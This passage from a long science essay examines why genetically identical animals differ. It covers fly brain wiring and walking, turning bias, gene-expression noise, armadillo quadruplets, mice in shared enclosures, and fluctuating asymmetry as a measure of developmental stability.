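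Comparing 36 measures with 37 others gives 1,332 pairs, and dozens of these would pass the usual test of significance by chance. If there were no real relationship, correlations in a sample of 103 flies would typically be within 0.1 of zero, but this one was −0.67, nearly seven standard errors from zero. Searching so many pairs may have exaggerated the correlation somewhat, but it can't have produced it. The same asymmetry was unrelated to how far a fly walked in total or how often she crossed between the stripes, so it doesn't simply reflect how vigorous a fly is.

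The correlation of −0.67 means that the asymmetry accounts for about 45% of the variance in path width. About a quarter of the variance is day-to-day fluctuation, which no fixed anatomy could predict. If these flies were as consistent as the ones in the repeated tests, the asymmetry accounts for about 60% of the lasting differences (0.45 / 0.75), which is remarkably high for a single anatomical feature. The Allen Institute says that the researchers could predict a fly's wiring from her walk. Such predictions would be better than guessing, but a correlation of 0.67 reduces the typical error by only about a quarter.

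The team found that the wiring in the medulla does not change in adult flies, which argues against the possibility that walking straight changed the wiring. The asymmetry could still be only a sign of some other difference elsewhere in the brain, so the team repeated the comparison in flies whose dorsal cluster neurons produced tetanus toxin, which stops the neurons from passing on signals. The anatomy still varied, but its correlation with path width fell to −0.002. If the asymmetry had merely accompanied the real cause, silencing these neurons should have left much of the correlation in place.

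The silenced flies also behaved abnormally in other ways. They tended to approach the stripes from the edges of the arena, and their paths were wider on average. Their walking may have become too disordered to correlate with anything, although this is less likely because they still responded to the stripes.

The next step was to create asymmetry and see whether flies walked straighter. In the preprint, the team tested 79 ordinary flies, chose the 20 with the widest paths, blocked one eye in each and tested them again. Their paths became narrower. Some narrowing was expected even without treatment, because with a correlation of 0.75 between tests, flies chosen for scoring 10 points above average should score only about 7.5 points above it the next time. But the paths of the whole group of 79 also narrowed with one eye blocked, which selection cannot explain.

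Blocking an eye makes a fly's vision lopsided in general, a much broader change than altering a few axons. The *Science* version reports a more direct test, in which inducing asymmetry in the dorsal cluster neurons themselves was enough to improve a fly's response to objects. Together with the silencing experiment, this is strong evidence that the asymmetry helps cause straight walking rather than just accompanying it.

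It is less clear why lopsided wiring should help. When a fly turns toward an object, the object's image moves from front to back across one eye and from back to front across the other. Biologists had suggested decades earlier that a fly needs to process these two motions unequally to keep the object in front of it. The medulla axons end in the part of the medulla that receives signals from the front of the visual field, which fits this suggestion. The team had not yet worked out how the extra axons on one side affect the signals.

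### Left turns and right turns

Researchers had found another such habit in flies five years before the path width finding. In *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2015) let hundreds of flies explore and recorded whether they turned left or right. Some flies strongly preferred left and others right. The bias lasted for life and appeared in every genotype they examined, including inbred lines, and two left-biased parents did not produce left-biased young.

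Even a fly that turned at random would usually show a slight bias, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (de Bivort et al., 2022) pooled about a decade of experiments in Y-shaped mazes, where a fly has to go left or right each time she crosses the center. The flies averaged about 435 turns each. If every turn were a fair coin toss, the share of right turns among flies with that many turns would have a standard deviation of about 0.024. The actual standard deviation was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the genotype, or four to eight times as large. Flies that made few turns explain only a little of the difference.

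The average share of right turns was 0.496, a very slight preference for left. In the pooled data, 47 of 569 genotypes had averages that differed significantly from the rest, while about 28 would be expected by chance. The claim that turning bias is not inherited at all therefore needs qualification. Genes may shift the average slightly, but these shifts are tiny compared with the differences between individuals of the same genotype.

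Buchanan and colleagues also checked whether turning bias comes from a lopsided body. They found no relationship between the bias and differences in leg length, the direction in which the gut twists or the way a fly folds her wings. The source seemed to be in the brain. Silencing certain neurons in the central complex, a region that helps to plan and carry out movement, made the biases more extreme. Silencing the dorsal cluster neurons, by contrast, destroyed the link between wiring and behavior. In a normal fly, the central complex neurons apparently limit the bias, so a fly's habits depend on how active such neurons are as well as on how they grew.

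Later experiments on turning bias found wiring that may underlie it. Some neurons carry signals from the central complex toward the cells that control the body, and left–right differences in the endings of these neurons correlated with a fly's bias. When researchers used light to make the neurons on one side more active than those on the other, the flies' turning shifted. They also switched the lamps on and off while the flies explored. A fly's bias in the light during the first half of the session correlated at 0.84 with her bias in the light during the second half, but at only 0.51 with her bias in the dark. For days, some flies consistently preferred left in the light and right in the dark.

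### The same fly in a different arena

That last result raises the question of whether all these habits persist across settings. A fly that always walks straight in one apparatus might do something else in another. Most experiments on individuality, including those on the crayfish and nearly all of those on the mollies, tested each animal in only one kind of setting.

In *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mathejczyk and colleagues tested the same flies in different settings. Removing one or both of the arena's two stripes greatly changed the flies' average behavior, but active flies remained more active than the others, and flies that kept to the edge still kept to it. The team also moved flies from the usual arena to one that showed the same stripes on an LED screen. Average behavior barely changed, but individual flies were consistent only in measures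 of general activity. How closely a fly oriented to the stripes or how much she avoided the center in the first arena did not predict the same behavior in the second.

In a larger experiment, the team tested about 400 flies in eight settings, which combined two temperatures (23°C and 32°C), light or darkness, and a small round arena or a Y-shaped maze. They correlated the flies' scores before and after a change of setting.

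| Measure | Temperature changed | Lighting changed | Arena changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Avoidance of the center | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Speed of turning | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Heat made most flies more active, but the slow ones stayed slow relative to the rest. A fly's scores on these three measures in one arena barely predicted its scores in a different one. The share of time a fly spent walking was more consistent, with modest correlations of 0.26 to 0.40 whichever of the three conditions changed.

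Some of the collapse in correlation between arenas may come from how the behavior was measured. In a maze with corridors 13.5 millimeters long, a fly is never far from a wall, so "avoiding the center" can hardly mean the same thing as in an open circle. Unreliable measures also limit the correlation. If a measure has a reliability of 0.75 in one arena and 0.30 in another, the expected correlation can't exceed 0.47 (the square root of 0.75 × 0.30), even if each fly's underlying tendency is the same in both. These explanations work less well for the LED arena, where the stripes matched the originals and the flies still walked between them.

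Individual flies' behavior was even less consistent between flying and walking. The researchers glued 73 flies to pins that let them rotate freely, had them fly in front of the two stripes, then released them to walk in front of the same screen. Flies' turning speed in flight was related to their turning speed while walking, which the researchers treat as a sign of attention to the stripes, but none of the exploration measures were related across the two conditions. Across all the walking experiments, repeatability ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 for most measures and was near zero for avoidance of the center.

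Mathejczyk and colleagues conclude that individuality persists across situations but weakens, least over days and most when flies enter a new arena or switch from walking to flying. That ranking seems sound for the measures they chose, but the word "persists" is more debatable. In comments on *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, the journal's reviewers objected that the paper still presented individual behavior as broadly stable. A fly's walking speed in one arena predicts almost nothing about her speed in another, which is not what most people mean by a stable personality.

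The findings also limit what the dorsal cluster neurons can explain. Their wiring is fixed in the adult, so a fly has the same asymmetry in every arena, but closely related measures of how she orients to the stripes were not consistent between the original arena and the LED one. Something about the setting must affect how the wiring shapes her behavior. In the original arena, the asymmetry is also unrelated to how far she walks, and her preference for left or right turns involves other neurons in another part of the brain. Hassan's team explained one habit with one circuit, which they knew to examine because of years of earlier work on how those neurons develop.

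## Whether the remaining variation is chance or unmeasured environment

Researchers can name the neurons responsible for the path a fly takes between two stripes, and the chance events that wired them. But they attribute most other differences between clones to chance only by elimination. Because the animals had the same genes and surroundings but still differed, researchers conclude that chance was the cause. In Quanta Magazine's *Nature Versus Nurture?*, Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, describes the usual objection that people can always attribute the difference to an unknown environmental factor.

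Neither premise is ever exactly true, so the case for chance depends on whether the exceptions are large enough to explain the differences, and whether there is evidence for chance that doesn't rely on ruling out other causes.

### Hidden differences in genes

Freund and colleagues (2013) raised inbred mice together in one enclosure (study reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*). They estimated that new mutations account for only 8 to 12 single-letter differences across the mouse genome, although repeated stretches and mobile pieces of DNA might also vary. So few changes, most of them without noticeable effect, can't easily explain why nearly every mouse differs from every other. Mutations that arise in an embryo's own cells are themselves chance events in development, so they aren't evidence against chance.

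### Hidden differences in surroundings

The claim that the surroundings were the same is much harder to defend. In *Microenvironmental Gene Expression Plasticity Among Individual Drosophila melanogaster*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured gene activity in 730 individual flies from 16 inbred lines. They kept the flies in one incubator, controlled their food, light, humidity, temperature, mating and social contact, and ran the procedure three times. About 61% of active genes still differed in activity between the three runs. Some of this difference came from how the samples were split for processing, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that identical protocols produce identical conditions.

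Lin and colleagues report that 23% of active genes varied among individuals of the same genotype. That figure matches their count of genes whose activity depended jointly on genotype, sex and run, so it seems to compare groups of about eight flies rather than single flies. A hidden difference in surroundings would produce differences between whole groups, whereas individual accidents tend to average out within a group. The team also offers a weaker argument for a response to the microenvironment, which is that many of the varying genes belonged to particular biological pathways, while random fluctuations should affect unrelated genes. But if one protein controls 50 genes, a chance shortage of that protein will change all 50 together.

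Mothers are another hidden cause of variation, as the large differences between broods of cloned mollies suggest. The roundworm *C. elegans* usually fertilizes its own eggs, so a laboratory strain has very little genetic variety. Perez and Lehner (2019), in *Vitellogenins*, explain that a worm supplies her eggs with more yolk as she ages, which changes several traits of her offspring. *Maternal age modulates progeny social behavior via a small RNA–neuropeptide axis* reports that young worms whose mothers were in their first day of adulthood backed away from a pheromone more readily than those whose mothers were in their third. An experimenter who mixed young from all three days might well mistake the resulting variation for noise.

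In mice, the mother's influence continues after birth. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that ordinary differences in maternal care among genetically identical mice correlated with differences in the pups' behavior and production of new brain cells. Gärtner's split-embryo experiments suggest that the womb is probably not the main source of variation, but the results that Leao and colleagues describe concern traits such as body and organ weight.

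Finding different epigenetic marks in two clones doesn't settle whether chance made them differ. Researchers often count these marks, such as the chemical marks behind the yellow and agouti mouse coats, among the hidden causes of variation. But a mark stores the effect of an earlier cause, which could have been the mother's diet, an experience or a random event in a cell.

Some experimenters randomize plants' positions and handling to spread differences in microenvironment evenly across genotypes. This makes comparisons between genotypes fair, but two plants of the same genotype can still grow in slightly different conditions. *Genetic Variation in the Nuclear and Organellar Genomes Modulates Stochastic Variation* provides a better test. If small stresses had caused the variation among plants of the same genotype, the chemicals that plants produce in response to stress should have varied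 unusually widely, but they did not.

### What "chance" means

Honegger and de Bivort call a feature stochastic if nobody can predict it in advance from variables that are easy to measure. A coin toss is stochastic in this practical sense, although someone who knew the coin's exact speed and spin could predict how it would land. No experiment on clones has tested the much stronger claim of randomness in principle, that even complete knowledge of the starting conditions would not be enough to predict the outcome.

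Most conclusions about individuality don't require the remaining variation to be random in principle. Even if the outcome of every molecular collision is fully determined, a breeder who standardizes genes and cages will still get varied animals, and nobody can predict an animal's habits from its pedigree and housing records. Randomness in principle matters to the question of whether an animal's life could have gone differently from exactly the same start.

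In practice, it matters more whether the variation begins outside or inside the animal. An experimenter who finds that a warm pipe is heating some of the cages can move them. But nobody can stop molecules from moving randomly inside a cell, so if that is the source, animals would differ even in a perfectly controlled laboratory.

### Two colors in one cell

Elowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, found a way to detect chance variation arising inside cells without making the cells' surroundings equal. They gave *E. coli* two genes for fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, with identical control sequences. They placed the genes on opposite sides of the chromosome, equally far from where copying starts, so that neither would systematically have more copies.

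Anything that affects the whole cell, such as temperature, food or the supply of enzymes that read genes, should affect cyan and yellow equally. If one cell has a brightness of 120 in both colors and its neighbor has 80 in both, something differs between the cells, and it might be environmental. If a cell has 110 in cyan and 90 in yellow, the gap must come from the random timing of the reactions at each gene, because no condition common to the whole cell can explain it.

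Elowitz and colleagues defined noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean. They called the part that differs between the two genes in one cell intrinsic ($\eta_{int}$) and the part that the two genes share extrinsic ($\eta_{ext}$). The squares add up:

$\eta_{int}^2 + \eta_{ext}^2 = \eta_{tot}^2$

| Bacteria | Intrinsic noise | Extrinsic noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repressor, genes fully active | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
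| Repressor present, strain MG22 | 19% | 32% | 37% |
| Repressor present, strain RP22 | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| RP22 with the repressor disabled | 6.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

The repressor protein cut the genes' output of fluorescent protein to 3 to 6% of its full level. Having fewer molecules increased the noise, as expected, and disabling the repressor removed most of the extra noise. Intrinsic noise made up about half of the total variance when the genes were fully active (5.5² / 7.7²) and about 26% and 37% in the two repressed strains.

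This is the best available answer to the objection about unknown environmental factors, at least for single cells, because an unknown factor would have to affect two matching genes in the same bacterium differently. Some of the extrinsic part also comes from chance. Elowitz and colleagues point out that any component that fluctuates randomly becomes a source of extrinsic noise for everything it interacts with. For example, a random shortage of the repressor would brighten both colors.

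Much of what looks like noise in mammalian cells has traceable causes. Foreman and Wollman (2020), in *Mammalian gene expression variability is explained by underlying cell state*, counted the RNA molecules from 150 genes in about 5,000 cells. They also recorded 13 features of each cell, including its volume, its stage in the cycle of growth and division, and its response to a chemical signal. These features explained most of the variation in RNA counts between cells. For most genes, the remaining variation was close to the Poisson limit, the variation expected if molecules appear and disappear independently at random.

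So an observer who ignored the cells' state would have greatly overestimated the noise in each gene, but some noise remained after the state was measured. A cell's state doesn't always determine its fate, either. In the slime mold study *Lineage priming and cell type proportioning*, some cells at the same point in the cell cycle became stalk and others became spores.

### Armadillo quadruplets

An animal has so many cells that independent fluctuations should nearly cancel out. If each of 10,000 cells is off by 40% at random, their average is off by only 0.4%. A random fluctuation can have a larger effect if it happens while an embryo has few cells and their descendants inherit it.

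Ballouz, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *The transcriptional legacy of developmental stochasticity*, looked for such events in nine-banded armadillos. They took blood from five litters of identical quadruplets three times over about 18 months. For each gene, they measured how much of its activity came from the mother's copy and how much from the father's. The two copies share a cell, so they serve the same purpose as the two colors in the bacteria.

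The team started with a process that biologists already knew to be random. Each cell in an early female embryo switches off one of its two X chromosomes, and all its descendants keep that one off. If $n$ cells choose independently with equal odds, the share that keeps a particular X active has a standard deviation of

$\sqrt{0.25 / n}$

For 25 cells this is 0.10, so a split of 60 to 40 is ordinary. For 10,000 cells it is only 0.005. Ballouz and colleagues estimated from the imbalances in 12 females that the choice took place when there were about 25 cells, with a plausible range of 10 to 100.

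The team then looked for lasting imbalances between gene copies on the other chromosomes. Guesswork would correctly match one of four siblings to its earlier blood sample on average. The team matched an average of 2.2 using these imbalances, and 2.56 using the X chromosome in females. About 700 genes per litter had strong imbalances, too many to be explained by new mutations, which typically number only about 20 per generation in mammals. The team estimates that most of the imbalances arose when the cells that would later form the blood numbered a few hundred.

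A better diet or an infection would normally affect both copies of a gene, so it is hard to see how either could give one sibling a lasting bias toward one copy. Two of the litters received leprosy bacteria after the first blood sample, as part of other research. Alternatively, cells using a particular copy may have multiplied faster in some siblings than in others. Ballouz and colleagues reply that the siblings had the same genes and environment, but this again relies on the assumption that their surroundings were equal.

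The imbalances are good evidence that early chance has permanent effects in a mammal, but not yet that it affects behavior. The team examined only blood, and the affected genes overlapped little between litters. According to Quanta Magazine, an earlier version of the work found that in one litter some of the affected genes were involved in muscle growth and the siblings differed noticeably in size, but this was a single litter of four.

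### How a small difference grows

A small early difference can grow if behavior amplifies it. Suppose one of two cloned sisters, by chance, explores for 10 minutes a day longer than the other. Exploring might lead her to more food, which makes her stronger and lets her explore still longer. Or it might tire her, so that she rests more and the gap narrows. After 10 weeks, the gap would be about 62 minutes a day if it grew by 20% a week, and about 1 minute if it shrank by 20% a week.

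| Week | Self-reinforcing gap (minutes) | Self-correcting gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 1.1 |

In reality, new accidents keep happening. Suppose many sisters start out identical and each gets a random push every week, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. After ten weeks, the standard deviation among the sisters is about 92 minutes with the reinforcing loop, 17 with the correcting loop and 32 with no loop. Correction keeps the differences small, but it can't remove them while new accidents continue.

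The loop works the same way whether the first 10 minutes came from a fluctuating protein or from a slightly warmer corner of the tank. Bierbach and colleagues raise the possibility that tiny differences in temperature, smell or the position of food might have started such loops in their isolated mollies. Such causes are very hard to rule out because they could be too small to measure. The loop also makes the surroundings unequal, even if they were equal at first, because a sister who explores more has different experiences. Since the accident and experience then produce the gap together, there is no sensible way to say how many of the 62 minutes are due to each.

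Amplification can also happen inside the body. *Isolating and quantifying the role of developmental noise in generating phenotypic variation* (Kiskowski, Glimm and colleagues, 2019) simulated the spots on leopard geckos' heads with a model in which pigment-producing activity promotes itself nearby and suppresses itself farther away. This turns tiny random fluctuations into distinct spots. Unlike a laboratory experiment, a simulation can hold genes and environment exactly constant. With every setting fixed, different starting fluctuations produced substantially different patterns. Changing the settings over the range needed to match eight real geckos produced more variation. The exact share of variation due to each source depends on the model, and nobody knows the molecular details of how real geckos form their spots.

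### Individuality without a loop

Lasting differences don't even require a reinforcing loop, as Ehlman, McNamara and colleagues (2026), in *Gradual development and chance beget individuality*, show with a series of models. In the simplest, all animals start with the same behavior, $b$, and each step adds a random change to wherever the animal already is:

$b_{t+1} = b_t + \varepsilon_t$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. No animal has a tendency to move up or down. But an animal that has drifted upward starts its next step from there, so its past stays with it.

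The team simulated 500 animals for 100 steps and calculated repeatability over windows of six steps. Repeatability rose to nearly 1 soon after birth and stayed there. After 50 steps, the variance between animals is about $50\sigma^2$, while the variance within one animal over six steps is only about $1.2\sigma^2$. Repeatability is therefore about 50 / 51.2, or 0.98. Because $\sigma^2$ cancels out, reducing the noise makes the differences between animals smaller but doesn't change their repeatability.

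Repeatability falls if the behavior has limits and each random step covers a large part of the possible range. It also falls if animals develop toward a common target. In one simulation, animals moved from 0 toward 30 in steps of 0.6 plus noise. Individuality was strong on the way, then nearly vanished once they arrived, partly because the model's rules erase an animal's earlier deviations when it reaches the target.

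Ehlman and colleagues also modeled animals that forage optimally given what they know. Each animal begins unsure whether food is plentiful or scarce and updates its belief as it finds food, which depends partly on luck. In a rich environment, an animal that forages more becomes more confident that food is plentiful and forages still more. In a poor environment, foraging more reveals the scarcity, which discourages further foraging. Individuality developed in both environments. It faded once the animals became certain about their environment, which often took longer than the simulation in the poor environment. In another version, finding food improved an animal's skill, which increased the advantage of lucky animals.

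In these models, chance alone can produce high repeatability in a behavior that develops gradually, so a biologist who finds it needs other evidence that the differences are useful or that a strong constraint maintains them. But the models assume chance and calculate its effects, so they don't show where the chance in real animals comes from. Luck in finding food, for example, depends on events in the environment that a sufficiently thorough observer could record.

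### Mice in a shared enclosure

Freund and colleagues watched differences develop in a setting that allowed plenty of feedback. They put 40 young female inbred mice into a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. For three months, 20 antennas recorded the mice's positions from tags under their skin. The team calculated each mouse's roaming entropy, which measures how evenly she spread her time over the enclosure. The score is zero for a mouse that stays at one antenna and highest for one that divides her time equally among all 20.

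The team added up each mouse's scores over four periods of 24 days. The variance of these running totals was 22 times as large at the end as in the first period. Much of that increase comes from adding the scores. If the spread of scores had stayed the same in every period, the variance would still have grown 4-fold if a mouse's scores in different periods were unrelated, and 16-fold if each mouse had kept the same score throughout. The mice did diverge, but the 22-fold increase greatly overstates how much.

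Later experiments support the finding of divergence. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* used average nightly scores instead of running totals, and differences among its 38 mice again grew over 12 weeks. Some kept roaming widely while others settled into smaller areas. Another group also found growing differences in a different shared habitat (*Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*).

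Mice that roamed more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation between new neurons and the final roaming total was 0.46, which is about 21% of the variance. The total number of antenna contacts, a rough measure of how much a mouse moved, had no clear relationship with new neurons. Roaming may promote the growth of neurons, or the neurons may encourage roaming. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, a later review, lists the new neurons' causal role as a key open question.

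Freund and colleagues suggest that small initial differences led the mice to different experiences, whose effects then accumulated. Their experiment can't identify those initial differences, but they list random gene regulation, position in the womb, a mother's stress and early handling as candidates. They took mice from as many litters as possible, which kept one family from dominating the results but made differences between mothers part of the variation between mice. Because all 40 mice lived together, each was also part of the others' environment, as in the hierarchies of cloned crayfish.

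In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice living in a complex enclosure with 40 in standard cages. The mice in the complex enclosure differed more from one another in only some of the traits measured.

### One early shock

In most of these experiments, nobody saw the chance event that started the divergence, but Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) recorded one in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*. They tested flies from 88 inbred lines, 64 flies at a time, in Y-shaped mazes with a green floor in one arm and blue floors in the other two. Half of the flies received a mild foot shock whenever they were in the green arm, while the control flies never did. Excluding unsuitable recordings left about 5,200 flies and nearly half a million decisions. Flies that could receive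 shocks spent 23.3% of their time on green, compared with 29.9% for the controls, so on average they learned to avoid it.

The shocks began at the same moment for every fly, whichever arm she was in. A fly in the green arm felt one within the first second, while a fly in a blue arm felt nothing until she entered the green one. After that, the same rules applied to both. Differences between flies that had started in different arms soon disappeared among the controls but persisted over many later decisions among the flies that could learn, especially in those that had initially preferred green and then learned well.

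The comparison with controls makes this better evidence for amplification than a record of growing differences alone. A fly's starting arm depended partly on her color preference and genotype, but the team found the effect even after grouping flies by initial preference. Learning is harder to separate from the effect of the shock itself, because some flies may be more sensitive to shocks. A simple measure of sensitivity did not predict performance, but Manna and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a more complicated relationship.

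The word "fundamental" in their title is also rather strong. The team simulated the flies with and without each source of variation. Leaving out the differences that flies brought to the test from their earlier lives made the simulations fit worst. Leaving out learning had a much smaller effect, and for some genotypes almost none. The test lasted only about 20 minutes, so the flies that started on green may have caught up with the others by the next day.

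## Fluctuating asymmetry as a measure of developmental stability

The two sides of one animal, like a person's two arms, share their genes and nearly all their surroundings, so comparing them leaves little doubt about hidden differences in genes or surroundings. The logic is the same as comparing two fluorescent colors in one bacterium, but it is applied to whole body parts, which can be measured with just a pair of calipers.

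Biologists hoped to use small random differences between the left and right sides of the body to measure developmental stability, or how well development resists random errors. Measuring those errors requires knowing what would have developed without them. Nobody knows how long a particular crayfish's leg should have been, but it presumably should have matched the leg on the other side. Palmer explains in *Waltzing with Asymmetry* that the two sides match by default. If cells respond to their distance from the midline and their position along the body, but have no information about which side they are on, both sides develop alike.

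Fluctuating asymmetry is random deviation from symmetry. Fruit fly geneticists connected small asymmetries with developmental stability in the early 1950s, and Leigh Van Valen defined the main types of asymmetry in 1962. Fluctuating asymmetry is what remains after the body has corrected some of the effects of developmental noise, so it doesn't measure noise alone. An embryo with little noise and poor correction can end up as asymmetrical as one with a lot of noise and good correction, and Palmer points out that nobody can yet measure noise and correction separately.

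### Three patterns of asymmetry

Some differences between an animal's left and right sides are random, and others are not. To find out which kind they have, biologists subtract the left measurement from the right in many animals and plot the differences.

| Type | Average of R − L | Shape of the distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating asymmetry | Zero | Bell curve | Bristle counts in fruit flies |
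| Directional asymmetry | Above or below zero | Usually a bell curve, shifted to one side | Human arms, of which the right is longer on average |
| Antisymmetry | Zero | Broad and flat, or two separate peaks | Lobster claws, of which either may be the large one |

Only fluctuating asymmetry is a plausible measure of noise, because the other kinds of asymmetry can have different causes. Genes or habitual use can produce directional asymmetry. In antisymmetry, chance may decide which side becomes larger, but not how large the difference is. In some crustaceans, the larger claw suppresses the growth of the other through the nervous system, much as neighboring neurons in a fly's brain cause each other to develop differently. Very unequal claws in a lobster may therefore be the result of normal development.

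The three types can also occur together in one population, as *A Multivariate Approach to Determine the Dimensionality of Human Facial Asymmetry* notes, and mild antisymmetry is hard to detect without a large sample. This has complicated research on sexual ornaments. Several experiments seemed to show that animals in poor condition have less symmetrical ornaments, but when Rowe, Repasky and Palmer (1997) reanalyzed the data in *Size-Dependent Asymmetry*, they found a pattern more like antisymmetry that varied with ornament size. Wear, damage or biased measurement could have produced the same pattern.

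Breeding experiments provide another check. If noise causes an asymmetry, its direction should be random, and parents shouldn't be able to pass that direction on. Consistent with this, experimenters who selected fruit flies for asymmetry toward one side, in their bristles and in the small simple eyes on top of their heads, failed to produce flies biased toward that side.

### Measuring a very small difference

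Two common indices are the mean of the absolute difference, $|R - L|$, and the variance of the signed difference, $R - L$. If $R - L$ is normally distributed around zero, the mean of $|R - L|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation of $R - L$.

The differences between left and right sides are often 1% of the size of the body part or less, so measurement error can easily be as large as the asymmetry itself. Suppose the true left-right differences in an insect's wing length have a variance of 0.010 mm², and measurement adds an independent error with a variance of 0.005 mm² to each difference. The measured variance is then 0.015 mm², which is 50% too high, and the mean of $|R - L|$ rises from 0.080 to 0.098 mm. Larger samples don't remove this bias, because an error in either direction counts as asymmetry. Even perfectly symmetrical wings would have a measured mean $|R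 - L|$ of 0.056 mm.

Measuring every wing twice lets researchers estimate measurement error and subtract it. Two readings of the same wing differ only because of error, so the disagreement between them gives the error variance of 0.005. Averaging the two readings halves that to 0.0025, and the variance of the averaged differences is 0.0125. Subtracting 0.0025 gives 0.010, the true value. *Associations Between Developmental Stability, Canalization, and Phenotypic Plasticity* applies an index of this type, FA10, to leaves whose halves were measured twice.

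The subtraction corrects the estimate for a group, but the error in any one animal's difference remains unknown. The subtraction also works only if the errors are random. Kozlov (2015), in *How reproducible are the measurements of leaf fluctuating asymmetry?*, had 31 experienced scientists measure scanned images of the same 100 birch leaves. Their median asymmetry values ranged from 0.000 to 0.074. Reproducibility among the scientists was only 0.074, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

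### Why one animal's asymmetry says little about its stability

In the standard model, each side of an animal develops independently toward the same target and deviates from it by a random amount. The variance of these deviations, $V_D$, is higher in less stable animals. The difference between the right and left sides, $R - L$, therefore has a variance of $2V_D$.

Each animal provides only one difference between its sides, which is weak evidence of how stable its development was. The most likely difference is zero, however unstable the animal. If animal B's development tends to produce differences twice as large as animal A's, B will still be more symmetrical than A about 30% of the time.

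Michael Whitlock worked out how much one difference can reveal. He published the idea in 1996 and corrected his formulas in 1998, as Houle, in *A simple model of the relationship between asymmetry and developmental stability*, recounts. The relevant quantity is again a repeatability, in this case the share of the variance in $|R - L|$ that comes from real differences in stability between animals. It is also the correlation one would expect between an animal's asymmetry and the asymmetry it would have if it could develop a second time:

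$\text{repeatability} = \dfrac{2}{\pi} - \dfrac{\pi - 2}{\pi \, CV^2}$

Here $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of $|R - L|$, its standard deviation divided by its mean. If all the animals were equally stable, the values of $|R - L|$ would form half a bell curve, which has a CV of about 0.76 however wide it is, and the formula would give zero. If the animals differ in stability, the sample contains more very symmetrical and very asymmetrical animals than half a bell curve would, and the CV is higher.

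Suppose the CV is 0.85. Its square is 0.7225, and $(\pi - 2)/\pi$ is 0.363, so the second term is 0.363 / 0.7225, or 0.503. Subtracting that from 0.637 gives a repeatability of about 0.13. In this sample, 13% of the variance in asymmetry comes from differences in stability and 87% comes from the randomness of a single draw. As the CV increases, the second term shrinks toward zero, so the repeatability cannot exceed $2/\pi$, or 0.64.

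Animals can differ greatly in developmental stability even when the repeatability is only 0.13. In Houle's version of the model, a CV of 0.85 requires the standard deviation of $V_D$ to be about 60% of its mean. If the standard deviation were as large as the mean, the repeatability would still be only 0.27 for $|R - L|$ and 0.20 for the squared difference.

Published CVs are often higher than 0.76, and some are above 1. Houle notes that such values would make developmental stability more variable than any kind of trait previously studied, which he takes as a hint that the model may be wrong. Van Dongen (1998), in *The distribution of individual fluctuating asymmetry*, offers a more ordinary explanation. His simulations show that a few antisymmetrical animals in a sample also raise the CV sharply. Measurement error raises it too, but only if the error is larger for some animals than for others.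 When he measured the shins of winter moths, he found a CV of 1.6, which the formula converts into a repeatability of about 0.49. He had found no damage under the microscope, and blind repeat measurements were consistent, but he couldn't tell whether the moths differed in stability or some of them were antisymmetrical. The formula is meaningful only if they differed in stability.

Measuring more body parts should help, just as testing a fish more often does. If ten traits each had a repeatability of 0.13, their average would have a reliability of 0.60. This assumes that one general tendency toward instability affects all ten traits equally. Organs that grow at different times may well differ in stability, in which case the average would not measure a single quantity.

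### Asymmetry in marbled crayfish

The German biologists who raised clonal marbled crayfish also compared the left and right sides of 168 juveniles, counting the smell organs on each antenna and the taste bristles on the legs of each side. Most asymmetries were within 3% in either direction, and the largest were about 6%. The average signed asymmetry was −0.34% for the smell organs and −0.32% for the taste bristles.

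These averages show only that neither side was usually ahead, though the biologists took them as evidence that their stock was in good health. In a population of very unstable crayfish, half might be 20% ahead on the left and half 20% ahead on the right, and the average would still be zero. The spread of the differences could bear on stability, but interpreting it would require a comparison with the spread in crayfish known to be unhealthy, or at least in another population.

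The asymmetries of the two organs were not correlated, and the biologists concluded that the organs develop semi-independently. They may be right, but their index kept the signs of the left-right differences. A crayfish that was unstable in every organ could easily have extra smell organs on the left and extra bristles on the right, so the signed differences would be uncorrelated even if instability were shared across organs. Ignoring the signs would make a better test, though still a weak one. If the repeatability were 0.13 for both organs, the expected correlation would be at most 0.13, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 168.

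Because a crayfish sheds its shell at each molt, the biologists could also follow one animal's asymmetry over time. In their example, the side with more smell organs changed twice between the sixth and fourteenth stages, and so did the side with more bristles on the second leg. The biologists think that the body corrects asymmetries once they become too large. Reversals alone are weak evidence for this, because if each molt added a random amount to one side or the other without correction, the difference would still change sides about once over eight molts on average. Stronger evidence would be that the differences stop growing, since uncorrected random changes accumulate. Palmer describes crabs whose limbs kept roughly the same small asymmetry, on the same side, as they grew.

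### Asymmetry as a sign of stress

If stress makes development less stable, conservationists could measure a few hundred leaves or wings and learn whether a population is in trouble before it starts to decline. In the 1990s this seemed promising. Sand lizards that developed at unfavorable temperatures had less symmetrical scales, and Palmer listed pollution, parasites, food shortage and inbreeding among the stresses that seemed to increase asymmetry. However, the 2002 review *Fluctuating asymmetry as an indicator of fitness* concluded that asymmetry does not consistently indicate either stress or fitness.

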